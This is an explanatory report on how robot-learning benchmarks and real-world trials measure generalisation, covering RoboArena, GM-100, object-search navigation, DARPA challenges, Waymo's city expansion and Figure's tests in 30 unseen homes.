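A simulation can be wrong in its pictures or in its physics. To correct the physics, Sedlacek and colleagues first replayed three movements recorded on a real arm and adjusted 14 friction and inertia values for the simulated arm's seven joints until it followed nearly the same path. To check the pictures, they then compared which parts of real and simulated images a model weighted most while the arm made the same movement. The similarity was 0.85 out of 1.

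They then ran nearly 800 pairs of trials, each with one on a real arm and one in a simulated copy of the same laboratory. The pairs covered three models, seven tasks and five of the 15 changes, in a scene none of the models had trained on. Three common measures show how well such results agree.

- *Pearson correlation* shows how closely the points follow a straight line when the real results are plotted against the simulated ones. A value of 1 is a perfect line. The simulation could still be too easy throughout, so it helps to check that the line passes through equal values, such as 0.5 in both.
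- *Spearman correlation* compares only the order. It is 1 if both tests rank the models identically, however different the scores.
- *Mean maximum rank violation* measures the cost of ranking mistakes. For each model, the tester finds the pairs that simulation puts in the wrong order, takes the largest real gap among them, and then averages over the models. If simulation swaps two models whose real scores are 0.6 and 0.5 and places a third correctly, the result is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) / 3, or about 0.07.

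Sedlacek and colleagues report that simulated and real scores had a strong Pearson correlation and were close to equal, with few ranking mistakes. This is the most direct evidence that a simulated score can stand in for a real one, but it covers a narrow range. The scores measured partial progress rather than finished tasks, and none of the five changes concerned the wording of instructions. Each combination of model, task and change had fewer than eight pairs of simulated and real results, so the agreement is much better supported overall than for any single combination.

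The evidence for RoboLab is thinner. Yang and colleagues compared its scores with ratings from RoboArena, a real-world test, for the four models that had both. The two ranked the models in the same order, giving a Spearman correlation of 1. But four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a simulation with no connection to reality would produce the right order about 4% of the time. The Pearson correlation was 0.68, and with four points, chance alone would produce one at least that strong about a third of the time. Four models are too few to support NVIDIA's statement that models rank in RoboLab as they do in the real world.

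Even when a simulated benchmark reliably ranks models in the same order as real-world tests, its success rates don't necessarily carry over. In tests by Wu and colleagues, their own model, LingBot-VLA, beat π0.5 both in RoboTwin 2.0 and on real robots, but it succeeded 89% of the time in the simulation's uncluttered scenes and 17% of the time on the real tasks. The tasks differed, so the gap doesn't reflect only the difference between simulation and reality.

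Simulation can also help train robots, even when it doesn't predict their real-world performance. Nasiriany and colleagues trained one model on 140 demonstrations from a real kitchen and another on those plus simulated data. The model trained with simulated data completed 80% of its real trials, compared with 62% for the other. They report 20 trials per task, although some of their percentages, such as 52%, can't come from 20 trials scored simply as success or failure.

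Most of these simulations also leave out soft objects. RoboLab has no cloth, cables or bags, so it can't test laundry, a household chore on which companies have published some of their strongest results. Yang and colleagues add that automatic scoring fails on open-ended jobs such as "clean up all the laundry", where a person has to judge whether the robot has finished.

### RoboArena: blind comparisons in several laboratories

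Real-world benchmarks usually try to make every laboratory set up the same scene. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, gave up on that and let each evaluator choose any scene and any task. Their network began with seven universities, all using the DROID arm on a movable table. A comparison works as follows:

1. The evaluator asks a central server for two models. The server picks them at random and does not reveal their names.
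2. The evaluator arranges some objects and writes an instruction.
3. The first model attempts the task. The evaluator puts everything back as it was, and the second model tries.
4. The evaluator scores each attempt from 0 to 100 for progress, chooses the better one and explains the choice in writing.

The server turns these choices into a ranking. The standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each robot model an ability θ and assumes that

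probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

If A's ability is one unit higher, it should win about 73% of comparisons. Leaderboards often convert abilities to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 64%.

This formula assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions, and in RoboArena they don't. If the task is to push a box that both models can push, the result is nearly a coin toss, whatever their abilities. Atreya and colleagues therefore sort the comparisons into groups t and estimate the difficulty of each:

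probability that A beats B = Σ ν_t · S(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τ_t) · [1 − S(θ_B + ψ_B,t − τ_t)]

Here S is the S-shaped function in the first formula, ν_t is the share of comparisons in the group, τ_t is the difficulty, and ψ is a model's particular strength or weakness at tasks of that kind. The algorithm estimates all of these from the evaluators' choices. Each term can be read roughly as the chance that A does well and B doesn't. Suppose A does well on 70% of moderately hard tasks and B on 50%. Then A alone does well in 35% of comparisons and B alone in 15%, a useful difference. On easy tasks, where they do well 98% and 95% of the time, the figures are about 5% and 2%, so we learn little from comparing them.

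The first published ranking used 612 comparisons of seven models. Atreya and colleagues also ran every model on every task, 4,284 trials in all, and found that blind comparisons produced a ranking closer to the one from these trials than a conventional test at a single site did.

A RoboArena rating shows which of two models people preferred, not how often either finished the task. A model may win by failing less badly, for example by knocking over one cup instead of two. The rules also do not require evaluators to check that the scene or task is absent from the training data, so some of the laboratories might test a model in a room like the ones it was trained in.

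Blind comparison has not prevented gaming either. Some competing teams left their assigned comparisons unfinished. This can distort a ranking even when the models' names are hidden, because a team may recognise its own model by the way it moves and abandon a comparison it is losing. In June 2026 the maintainers announced that they had seen some evidence of manipulation and had taken steps to protect the benchmark, according to Pertsch's (2026) post *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*. The leaderboard now marks models with few comparisons. One of these, from the Chinese start-up Spirit, was competing for first place when *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* appeared. Readers should give the ratings of marked models little weight, even when they are high.

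### GM-100: a hundred tasks on real robots

*The Great March 100* (2026), or GM-100, is a fixed list of 100 real tasks, so it offers less variety than RoboArena but provides a success rate. Its designers chose the tasks after studying how people handle objects, and included both rare and common actions. They released it with more than 13,000 demonstrations on two types of robot.

Wu and colleagues at the robot software company Robbyant ran the largest published test on GM-100. They used four types of robot and fine-tuned each model on 130 demonstrations per task and robot. Each model then had 15 trials per task on each robot. A trial counted as a success if the robot finished every step within three minutes. Trials ended early after a collision or three failed steps in a row.

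| Model | Tasks completed | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA (Robbyant) | 16.9% | 35.2% |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 13.0% | 27.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 (Nvidia) | 7.3% | 16.7% |
| WALL-OSS | 3.9% | 10.7% |

The test conditions favoured the robots. They had practised all the tasks, the objects came from a standard list, and each model ran on the same physical machine that had supplied its demonstrations. Wu and colleagues changed little between training and testing except the exact positions of the objects. All the tasks took place at a table, with the robot's base and waist fixed. A success rate of 17% under these conditions, in January 2026, is hard to reconcile with the impression company videos give, though the designers deliberately chose difficult tasks.

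Results also vary widely around the average, both by task and by robot. On one robot, LingBot-VLA completed one task in all 15 trials and failed every trial of more than two dozen others. GR00T N1.6 completed 14.3% of trials on a robot that was common in its earlier training data and 3.3% on another. Anyone using GM-100 to choose a model should look at the results for the tasks and robot closest to their own.

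Robbyant ran the test, and its own model won. To limit bias, it trained all the models the same way and ran them in random order on the same machines, and it promised to publish the recordings. An independent repeat of the test would still be stronger evidence than the recordings.

### Competitions

RoboCup@Home, a league of the international RoboCup competition, tests robots in conditions closer to those of a household. They must drive, talk to people and handle objects in realistic domestic settings, with tasks such as carrying luggage, receiving guests, serving in a restaurant and clearing a table. *Adaptive Domestic Service Robotics through Foundation Models for Perception, Interaction, and Action*, by Memmesheimer, Pavlichenko and colleagues, describes the robot of their University of Bonn team, NimbRo. The team won the league in which teams choose their own robots in 2024 and came second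 in 2025.

The rooms and objects are new to the robots when the teams arrive, but may be familiar by the time scoring starts. For the 2026 season, the Bonn team developed a way to label pictures of the competition's objects on site and quickly retrain the software that recognises them. The team combines this with models that can find an unlabelled object from a description. In the 2024 final, the team's two robots handled unlabelled objects and poured an egg into a pan.

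A team's placing in the competition depends on who else entered and doesn't give a success rate. The competition is more useful for showing what a well-prepared team can get a complete robot to do on a fixed day, in front of judges, with people moving around. The December 2026 Humanoids conference has a challenge in *loco-manipulation*, which means walking and handling objects in one task. An earlier contest of this kind, the DARPA Robotics Challenge, ended in 2015 with finals in which robots had to open a door, turn a valve and climb stairs at a mock disaster site. People guided them remotely, so the results don't show how well the robots could have interpreted the scene alone.

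### Matching benchmarks to the claim

None of the benchmarks above directly tests Version 1, in which a robot explores a place and reports on it. Navigation has separate benchmarks. Several of the benchmarks above are relevant to Version 2, in which a robot does familiar chores in unfamiliar places, but most of their tasks are much shorter than a household chore.

The closest benchmarks to Version 3 are RoboCasa365, which has 16 held-out tasks, and RoboArena, where an evaluator can invent a task on the spot. Neither tests judgement, because a person decides what needs doing and puts it in the instruction. A robot that passed both might still wipe a floor before picking up the broken glass on it.

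No benchmark in the table tests whether a robot can keep working after its body changes, for example when a joint jams. The developers have trained each model on the type of robot used in the test. The benchmarks also include almost no unexpected events. The simulations fix the conditions before each trial starts, and only RoboCup@Home puts the robot among people who may get in its way.

| Benchmark | New place | New object | New task | New wording | Event partway | Changed body | Version it bears on |
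|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa365 | Yes | New appliances | Yes, 16 tasks | No | No | No | 2, and the unfamiliar tasks in 3 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | Not usually | Not usually | Not usually | No | No | No | 2, if testers hold out scenes |
| MobileManiBench | Yes | Yes, in familiar categories | No | No | No | No | 2, single actions only |
| RoboLab-120 | Yes | Not controlled | No | Yes | No | No | 2, at a table |
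| REALM | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 2, at a table |
| RoboArena | Evaluator's choice | Evaluator's choice | Evaluator's choice | Evaluator's choice | No | No | 2 and part of 3, at a table |
| GM-100, as Wu and colleagues ran it | No | No | No | No | No | No | None directly |
| RoboCup@Home | Yes, after preparation on site | Some | No | Yes | People nearby | No | 2 |

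## Finding the way and understanding unfamiliar buildings, streets and terrain

Version 1 of the claim requires a robot to explore an unfamiliar place and report on it, without handling anything. By the end of 2026, robots could do most parts of this in separate tests, but none had met the proposed pass mark of 90% in 30 unseen places without human help. The best simulated robots find about 70% of the objects they look for in unseen homes. The team that won a major rescue contest in November 2026 steered its robots by hand for almost 40% of each run. Driverless taxis have been developed with far more data, but the leading operator uses them only on roads it has already mapped.

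### Exploring without a map

A robot that enters a flat for the first time can start with a blank grid. Its depth camera or laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. The software uses these distances to mark squares as free or occupied and leaves the rest unknown. Roboticists call the edge where free squares meet unknown ones a *frontier*. In frontier exploration, which Brian Yamauchi published in 1997, the robot drives to a frontier, fills in the squares it can now measure, and chooses another frontier. It stops when it can reach no more frontiers.

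The nearest frontier is not always the best choice. VLFM, a system from 2024, compares the camera's view towards each frontier with the name of the object the robot is looking for. If the robot is looking for a mug and sees a towel rail through one doorway and a worktop through another, it heads for the worktop.

To find "the blue mug", the robot also needs a map that it can search by language. OK-Robot's map, described earlier, does this by matching the string of numbers for each cube of space against one for the request. A common measure of the match is *cosine similarity*:

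match = (v · t) / (‖v‖ × ‖t‖)

where v is the string for one cube and t is the string for the request. Real strings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the request becomes (4, 3) and the cube with the mug holds (12, 5). The match is (4 × 12 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 13), or 0.97. A blue bowl at (3, 4) would score 0.96, and a sofa at (0, 5) would score 0.60.

The software picks the mug here by a narrow margin. If the owner has taken the mug to work, the bowl becomes the best match, and the robot may report it as the mug. Version 1 requires the robot to notice when something is missing, so the robot needs a second check. *SAP-Nav* (2026) describes one. When the software judges that the robot has a good enough view of a candidate, it highlights the candidate in the picture and asks a vision-language model whether it matches the request.

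Some systems don't use a 3D map. *Memory Over Maps* (2026) keeps the pictures from the robot's tour and searches them for the best match to each request. In its tests, it performed about the same on familiar and unfamiliar object names, whereas systems trained on particular names did much worse on new ones.

### Searching for objects in simulated homes

The main test of this ability is *object-goal navigation*, in which a simulated robot starts at a random spot in an unfamiliar home and has to find a named object, such as a flower vase. One of the most widely used versions, HM3D-OVON, uses 3D scans of real homes. Its hardest part has 3,000 trials in 36 homes, with 49 object names that never appeared as goals in training.

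Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *StopWatch*, tested their own system on this benchmark. At each of up to 500 steps, their robot can move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees or stop. A trial succeeds only if the robot chooses to stop within 25 cm of a place with a view of the object.

A success rate doesn't show whether the robot went straight to the vase or searched every room twice. Researchers therefore also report *success weighted by path length* (SPL):

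SPL = (1/N) · Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

where N is the number of trials, Sᵢ is 1 if trial i succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the object and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. Four invented trials show how it works.

| Trial | Shortest path | Path driven | Found | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 m | 10 m | Yes | 0.80 |
| 2 | 5 m | 20 m | Yes | 0.25 |
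| 3 | 6 m | 7 m | No | 0 |
| 4 | 9 m | 12 m | Yes | 0.75 |

The success rate is 75%, but the SPL is 1.80 / 4, or 45%.

SPL is a harsh measure of search, because only a robot that already knew where the vase was could take the shortest path. A person searching a stranger's home would also open some wrong doors. Liu and colleagues therefore also compare their robot's path with that of a program that explores by frontiers and recognises the object without error. Their system scores 36.5% by SPL and 50.7% by this second measure.

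The table shows their success rates in homes absent from training. The corrected scoring fixes errors that the team found in the benchmark.

| Objects the robot has to find | Official scoring | Corrected scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Six common kinds | 83.0% | 83.6% |
| Names used as goals in training | 60.4% | 77.6% |
| Names never used as goals in training | 53.9% | 69.6% |

Several other systems score about the same under the official rules. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) gives 53.1% on unseen names for its own model and 54.0% for a rival, ABot-N0. Liu and colleagues tested neither, because they compared only systems with published models and similar set-ups. All these systems learned from huge numbers of simulated examples. *ABot-N0* (2026) describes 1.8 million training paths for object search alone. *DRIVE-Nav* (2026) reports 50.2% on HM3D-OVON with no navigation training,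 so the extra training seems to have added only a few points.

Part of the shortfall comes from the benchmark. Its official rules give no credit to a robot that stops at a couch if the couch is labeled "sofa" in the scan. Some other objects have the wrong label or none. Liu and colleagues checked the trials by hand and dropped about a quarter of those with unseen names. Even the frontier program, which has perfect recognition, scores only 72% under the official rules, compared with 96% under the corrected ones.

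Two features of the benchmark make the scores look better than they would in practice. Many of the objects are within 4 metres of the starting point, according to *EffiNav* (2026), so some trials need little exploration. The 69.6% score also comes from 2,309 trials in only 36 homes. If the correlation between trials in the same home were 0.2, as in the earlier example, they would be worth only about 170 independent trials. On two other sets of scanned or computer-made homes, the same system found 49.9% and 56.4% of the objects.

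### Reaching the vase and driving past it

Most of the failures that Liu and colleagues examined came from not recognising the object rather than from poor exploration. A single network trained to turn camera images directly into movements came within 25 cm of the goal in 76% of trials but succeeded in only 52%. In one trial of another team's system, a robot looking for a vase had it in view after 40 steps, but turned away and stopped 7.4 metres from it.

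The team then gave a network of the same design the correct list of objects in view and the true distance to the goal before each movement, and it succeeded in 89% of the same trials. They attribute the difference to the training data, because each demonstration contains dozens of examples of searching but only one of stopping, at the very end.

One system for finding objects splits the work between two models. The first looks at the pictures and writes a short note, saying, for example, which objects are visible and whether the target, such as a vase, is within half a metre. The second uses the note and the pictures to choose the next movement. When a single model did both jobs, it found fewer objects than a model that wrote no notes. The two-model system still misses small or thin things, such as hangers, bottles and books. In one trial it stopped 13.2 metres from the nearest book because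 the first model had wrongly reported one in view.

General models are now better at this recognition step. GPT-6 Astra detected the goal in 95.9% of the images where it was visible, compared with 77.9% for the team's own model. When Astra wrote the lists of objects, success rose from 78.6% to 81.4%, with the true distances supplied in both cases. But Astra needed at least 9.3 seconds per step, so a search of 100 steps would take more than 15 minutes, and many of those steps would only turn the robot on the spot.

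All these results come from simulated homes in which nothing moves. The best evidence from real homes is older. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet and colleagues, 2023) tested robots in six homes that they had never entered and had no maps of. A system with separate parts for mapping, recognition and planning found the object in 90% of trials. A single network trained end to end fell from 77% in simulation to 23% in the real homes, because real pictures looked too different from simulated ones. The 90% matches the proposed mark, but the test covered a fifth of the proposed number of homes, and the robots looked only for common kinds of object. They also only had to find the object, whereas a robot sent to check a boiler may have to report whether it is under water.

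### Answering questions about a place

In another type of test, a model answers questions about a place after a robot has toured it. OpenEQA, published by Meta researchers in 2024, contains more than 1,600 human-written questions about some 180 real places. A question might be whether the back door was open or where somebody could sit down to eat. In one version, the model receives a recording of the tour, and in the other it explores a simulated copy of the place and decides when it has seen enough to answer.

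A correct answer can be worded in many ways, so a language model compares each answer with a person's and marks it from 1 to 5. The software converts the marks to a percentage, from 0% for a 1 to 100% for a 5. On the recorded tours, the best model at the time, GPT-4V, scored 48.5%, and people scored 85.9%. GPT-4V is now several generations old, and Astra's results in the object search suggest that newer models would do much better on questions about what is visible. Questions about layout may still be hard, since language models had trouble remembering the layout of a space in the robot tests by Berman and colleagues.

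Version 1 is stricter because the robot has to answer every question correctly. If a robot gets each answer right 90% of the time, only about 59% of its five-answer reports will be free of errors. To get 90% of these reports entirely right, it needs about 98% accuracy on each question.

### Underground and after a tornado

The US defence research agency DARPA has tested exploration in much rougher places. Its Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, sent robots into mines, a cave and an unfinished nuclear power station. breakingnews.fr's *Des robots prennent le contrôle d'une centrale nucléaire pour le défi souterrain* describes the round at the power station, in Washington State in 2020. Ten teams had to find objects in a maze of corridors, stairs and shafts that no team member could enter. The objects included a red backpack, a talking mannequin and a pipe leaking carbon dioxide. DARPA's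 staff put some of them on ledges that only a drone could see.

The robots had to report the position of each object to a human operator outside. Radio signals travel badly through concrete, so some teams' robots dropped small signal repeaters behind them. When the link still failed, the robots had to continue on their own. The operator also had to use judgment. In one case, a robot detected carbon dioxide, and the operator decided the reading was probably genuine before submitting its position.

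In the final, held in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021, teams scored one point for each object their robots reported in about the right place. CERBERUS and the Australian team CSIRO Data61 each scored 23 of a possible 40 points, and CERBERUS won on a tie-break. Each team had one person supervising its whole group of robots.

DARPA's Triage Challenge also requires medical judgement, as robots have to find injured people, assess them and help medics decide whom to treat first. Fourteen teams entered the final, according to Tucker (2026), *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous*. DARPA held it in November 2026 at a disaster training centre in Texas, with a simulated tornado and simulated attacks on a military base and critical infrastructure. An earlier round, in 2025, included smoke and darkness, according to Smith (2025), *DARPA Triage Challenge Names DART, MSAI as Top Performers in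 Second-Year Event*.

The University of Maryland's team, RoboScout, won the $1.5 million first prize (Herschbach, 2026, *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage*). Its drones search open ground and mark casualties on a map, while three four-legged robots look inside buildings and under vehicles. The robots must stay at least two metres from a casualty, so they measure vital signs with cameras. Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026) explains the method. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the face. The software measures how often the colour varies, so 1.2 variations a second means a pulse of 72 beats a minute. A 3D camera measures breathing from the movement of the chest.

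About 500 actors with artificial wounds played most of the casualties. DARPA compared each team with two medics working alone. According to UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*, RoboScout and its medics found every casualty, while the medics without robots found about half. RoboScout and its medics also identified three people who seemed stable at first but were getting worse from internal bleeding.

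This is a strong result for robots that help people, and DARPA rather than the team ran the test. It is weaker evidence for Version 1 because RoboScout's operators controlled the robots by hand for almost 40% of each run, or about ten minutes of a 25-minute run. Infobae reports that this was just under the limit for an autonomy bonus. The result also doesn't separate what the robots found from what the medics found.

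The number of casualties was small too. TecnoAndroid's *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* gives 34 for each semi-final scenario, but elsewhere gives 54 for the tornado scenario. By the rule of three, a system that found all 34 could still miss almost one casualty in ten over the long run. The teams also trained their medical software mainly on simulated injuries. RoboScout used more than 5,000 images of injured people, according to Infobae. DARPA's programme manager, Jeremy Pamplin, told reporters that the teams still have to check their models on data from real trauma patients.

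DARPA also runs RACER, a programme for driverless off-road vehicles. In October 2026, four of its vehicles crossed an army training range in Kentucky to look for simulated targets, and a person had to approve any shot. OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* explains that an operator marked a passable corridor on a map, and the vehicles used their own sensors to work out how to drive along it. The vehicles therefore dealt with unfamiliar ground but did not choose the general route. DARPA presented this as a demonstration for invited visitors, and the accounts of it give no success rate.

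### Driverless taxis in a new city

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has moved into unfamiliar places more often than any household robot company, and regulators collect data on the results. It starts by mapping each city, and its cars use the map to keep track of their position (Wessling, 2025). People drive the cars at first. In Sacramento, for example, Waymo began manual driving in February 2026 so that its software could learn the city's streets (Waymo, 2026).

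Engineers then compare the software's driving with a proven baseline and look for local differences. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes adjusting the software where necessary and retesting it on the road and in simulation. The company says that each new city needs fewer adjustments than the last. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo practised winter driving in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York before entering Denver.

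San Diego shows how long the process takes.

| Date | Step in San Diego |
|---|---|
| 3 November 2025 | Waymo starts driving in the city |
| 8 July 2026 | Waymo announces that cars will soon run with nobody behind the wheel, for employees only |
| 2 September 2026 | Waymo begins to invite members of the public |
| 14 October 2026 | Anyone can order a ride |

Researchers call a robot's performance *zero-shot* when it required no data collection or retraining for the particular place, object or task. Waymo's driving in San Diego was not zero-shot, because the company first spent months collecting data there. But a map shows only what stays in place, so the software still has to handle each swerving cyclist or lorry blocking a lane without having met that particular event before. Waymo's cars are therefore good evidence that a robot can cope with new events on familiar streets, but little evidence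 that it can cope with unfamiliar streets.

The cars also get human help. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the California regulator's data. From July to September 2026, Waymo's cars in the state drove 33.3 million miles and stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times, or about once every 200 miles. The rate was the same as in the previous quarter.

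Under the proposed pass marks, a ride with remote help counts as a failure. Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in that period, so if every stop had interrupted a different ride, about 96% of rides would have needed no help. But the cars had no passenger for almost half their miles, so if the stops were spread evenly over the miles, the figure would be nearer 98%. Either way, in places it had mapped, Waymo would pass the 90% mark but miss the 99% mark for unsupervised work. The data do not show what the remote staff did at each stop, and some of the help may have been trivial.

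Waymo's safety record is strong. In September 2026, the company published an analysis of more than 270 million miles driven up to the end of June, which found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. These are Waymo's own figures, but the research behind them has passed peer review and the company has to report its crashes to federal authorities, according to Quartz (2026). In California, the regulator's count of all collisions, including minor ones, fell from 291 to 201 between the second and third quarters, even though the cars drove 18% more miles.

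The analysis covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco but leaves out newer cities such as Nashville and Orlando, so it doesn't show how safe the cars are in their first months somewhere new. It also provides little evidence about deaths, because US drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles and would have had only about three over the distance studied.

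Waymo is nevertheless expanding quickly. By early September it served the public in 14 US cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) with more than 4,000 vehicles (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa*). In late October it announced nearly 250 more square miles in five areas, all within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The pace suggests that each new place takes less work than it used to. However, Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, then returned to them gradually.

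People disagree about whether better AI could make the preparation unnecessary. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the largest models still make things up, and that a car on the road cannot start over after a mistake. He has a commercial reason to argue this, because some competitors rely on a single end-to-end model and Waymo doesn't, but the argument applies to any robot that works near people.

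### Pavements, pipelines and the seabed

Delivery robots on pavements, like driverless taxis, usually work in neighbourhoods that the operator has mapped, with staff who can help remotely. The robots travel more slowly than the taxis, so one that cannot determine what to do can stop, though it may block a wheelchair user's path.

Inspection robots in factories and power stations often repeat a route that a person has shown them. The building is familiar, and only conditions inside it change, such as when a gauge reads too high or a bearing overheats. This is useful, but it tests the reporting half of Version 1, not the exploring half.

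Underwater robots come closer to exploring, since much of the seabed has no detailed map. Satellite navigation doesn't work below the surface, and cameras see only a few metres in murky water, so the robots rely on sonar and on measurements of their own speed. Their position errors build up, as they do for a robot that counts wheel turns. A robot that drifted by half a metre for every 100 metres travelled would be 50 metres off after ten kilometres. People usually interpret the recordings afterwards, so the robot has to map the place but doesn't have to understand it.

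### Familiar homes and new layouts

A common objection is that robots look capable in familiar homes but struggle when the layout changes. Alper Canberk, a research director at Sunday, the company that makes Memo, raises this point in an interview with WFTV, an Orlando television station. He asks whether a model has learned how homes are generally arranged or is "simply exploiting familiarity". A robot with the first kind of model could look for a dishwasher near the sink in any kitchen, while a robot with the second would drive to where the dishwasher was last time.

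The handling benchmarks described earlier can settle this objection, but the object-search scores can't, because every home in the object-search tests is new to the robot and there is no familiar home to compare it with. In the handling benchmarks, new scenes lowered success at single actions only modestly, but robots almost never finished a multi-step task in a new kitchen. So the objection holds mainly for long chores, in which the robot has to find its way back to things it can no longer see.

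Sunday trains its robot, Memo, with 3D maps of homes and gives it a map to use while it works. Canberk, who works for the company, says it scanned more than 500 homes and collected over 10,000 hours of navigation data, and that Memo then began to use the map as a guide in homes it had never entered. He gives no success rates. Memo can do its chores in a new home after a scan, much as a Waymo car can drive in a new city after a survey, but Version 1 begins before either would have a map.

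## Household chores in homes absent from the training data

Under version 2 of the claim, a robot does chores it has already learned, in homes it has never entered and with objects it has never handled. Figure ran an unusually large test in September 2026, in which its humanoid completed 56% of its attempts in 30 unseen homes. Two months earlier, Sunday had reported a 99.1% success rate for its robot Memo, but on a single chore, which the company scored garment by garment. Neither result meets the proposed standard for supervised household use, which is completing 90% of whole chores in a test run by an outside body.

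### Training in a hundred homes

In April 2025, Physical Intelligence released π0.5, a vision-language-action model, and ran it on wheeled robots with two arms. The company reported that these robots could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside the training data, working for 10 to 15 minutes at a time. Its staff had recorded about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in about 100 homes. These recordings made up 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other sources, such as arms fixed to tables, robots in laboratories, and captioned pictures from the web.

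The company then tested how much the number of homes mattered. It trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, giving each version the same number of examples so that any improvement would come from variety rather than quantity. It tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms that none had trained in, where the robots had to put dishes in a sink, things in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and make a bed. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations.

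The company also trained a model on recordings from the test rooms, and it did about as well as the model trained in 104 other places. This suggests that after about a hundred homes, an unfamiliar room was no longer the main difficulty, and that the remaining mistakes came from the chores. The evidence is limited because each model had about 40 trials, too few to reliably detect a real difference of ten points between them.

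New homes also contain new objects. In another test, the robot faced five objects on a kitchen counter and had to pick up the one named in the instruction, which the testers had placed further away than the rest. A robot that ignored the instruction would choose correctly about 20% of the time. Training in more homes helped the robot choose correctly, but it helped more with familiar kinds of object, such as tongs, than with kinds absent from training, such as a funnel or a pill bottle. The captioned web pictures helped a lot with the absent kinds.

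Physical Intelligence held its final trials in three real homes, where it says the robots succeeded consistently. However, it gave points for partly finished chores. A robot earned one point for each of four dishes it picked up and another for each one it put in the sink, so it scored 75% if it put three dishes in the sink and never touched the fourth. A robot that left a shirt hanging over the edge of the laundry basket scored two points out of three. The averages can't be compared with the proposed pass mark, which counts only finished chores.

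Physical Intelligence also removed cancelled trials from its results, including some that it had cancelled because the robot broke down or ran out of time, though a household would still experience those failures. The company acknowledges that the robot failed with unfamiliar drawer handles, that its arm sometimes hid the spill it was supposed to wipe, and that the robot could open and close the same drawer several times while putting things away.

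### Figure's 30 rented homes

Figure published its results for Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix 02, on 17 September 2026. Helix 02 had needed data from the places where it would work. Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes where the company had never collected data, and the robots used the beds and sofas already there.

The company did bring its own toys, towels and bedding. It set these objects aside before the experiments began. An AI model then checked that none of them appeared in the recordings used to teach the three chores, and people reviewed its findings, according to Infobae. Figure also fixed the scoring rules in advance:

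| Chore | What counts as success | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys are in a basket | One minute per toy |
| Folding towels | Each towel's four corners nearly meet, to within an inch (2.5 cm) | Three minutes per towel |
| Making a bed | The pillows and both corners of the duvet reach the top third of the bed, and the duvet is smooth | One minute per pillow and per side of the duvet |

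These limits are close to the proposed one, which is ten times as long as a person would take. If a person folds a towel in 15 seconds, the proposed limit would be two and a half minutes, while Figure allowed three. Partial completion and any safety intervention counted as failures.

Figure used one fixed model for each chore in all 30 homes. Training produces many saved versions of a model, and picking the one that does best in the test homes would inflate the score, but Figure did not use any test results to choose. Because it trained a separate model for each chore, all three from the same base, the test doesn't show whether one model could finish the towels and then move on to the bed.

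Figure's videos, which run to about four hours in total according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), show what a successful attempt looks like. In one, the robot clears a living room in about a minute and a half. It misses its first grasp of the last object, changes its angle and tries again. In another, it takes more than five minutes to fold four towels. In the living-room video, a person hands the robot a basket. If this happened in the scored trials, an independent tester would have to decide whether it counted as preparation or help.

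Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that the percentage comes from 237 successes in 420 attempts. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval would be 52% to 61%, but Figure ran an average of 14 in each home. With a correlation of 0.2 between trials in the same home, the value used earlier as an illustration, the 420 trials would be equivalent to about 117 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 47% and 65%, still far below 90%.

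The total also combines three chores, so a buyer can't tell whether the robot was much better at one, such as folding towels, than at another, such as making beds, or how many of the 183 failures were safety stops and how many were due to a single toy left under a chair.

### What the comparison isolates

Figure ran the same test with a second network, which had the same design as Helix 2.5 and was trained in the same way on the same recordings of the three chores. The second network started from random numbers, while Helix 2.5 had already gone through *pretraining*, a first stage of training on broad data, using Index, Figure's own collection of human behaviour. Figure scored both without revealing which model was running. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, it also reset the rooms in the same way for both.

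The second network succeeded in 9% of its trials by most accounts and in 8.3% according to Леви. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because 8.3% would round to 8%. One figure may be the share of all attempts and the other an average over the three chores. The discrepancy matters little, because even if the 8.3% came from only 60 trials, the confidence interval would run from about 4% to 18%, far from the result for Helix 2.5.

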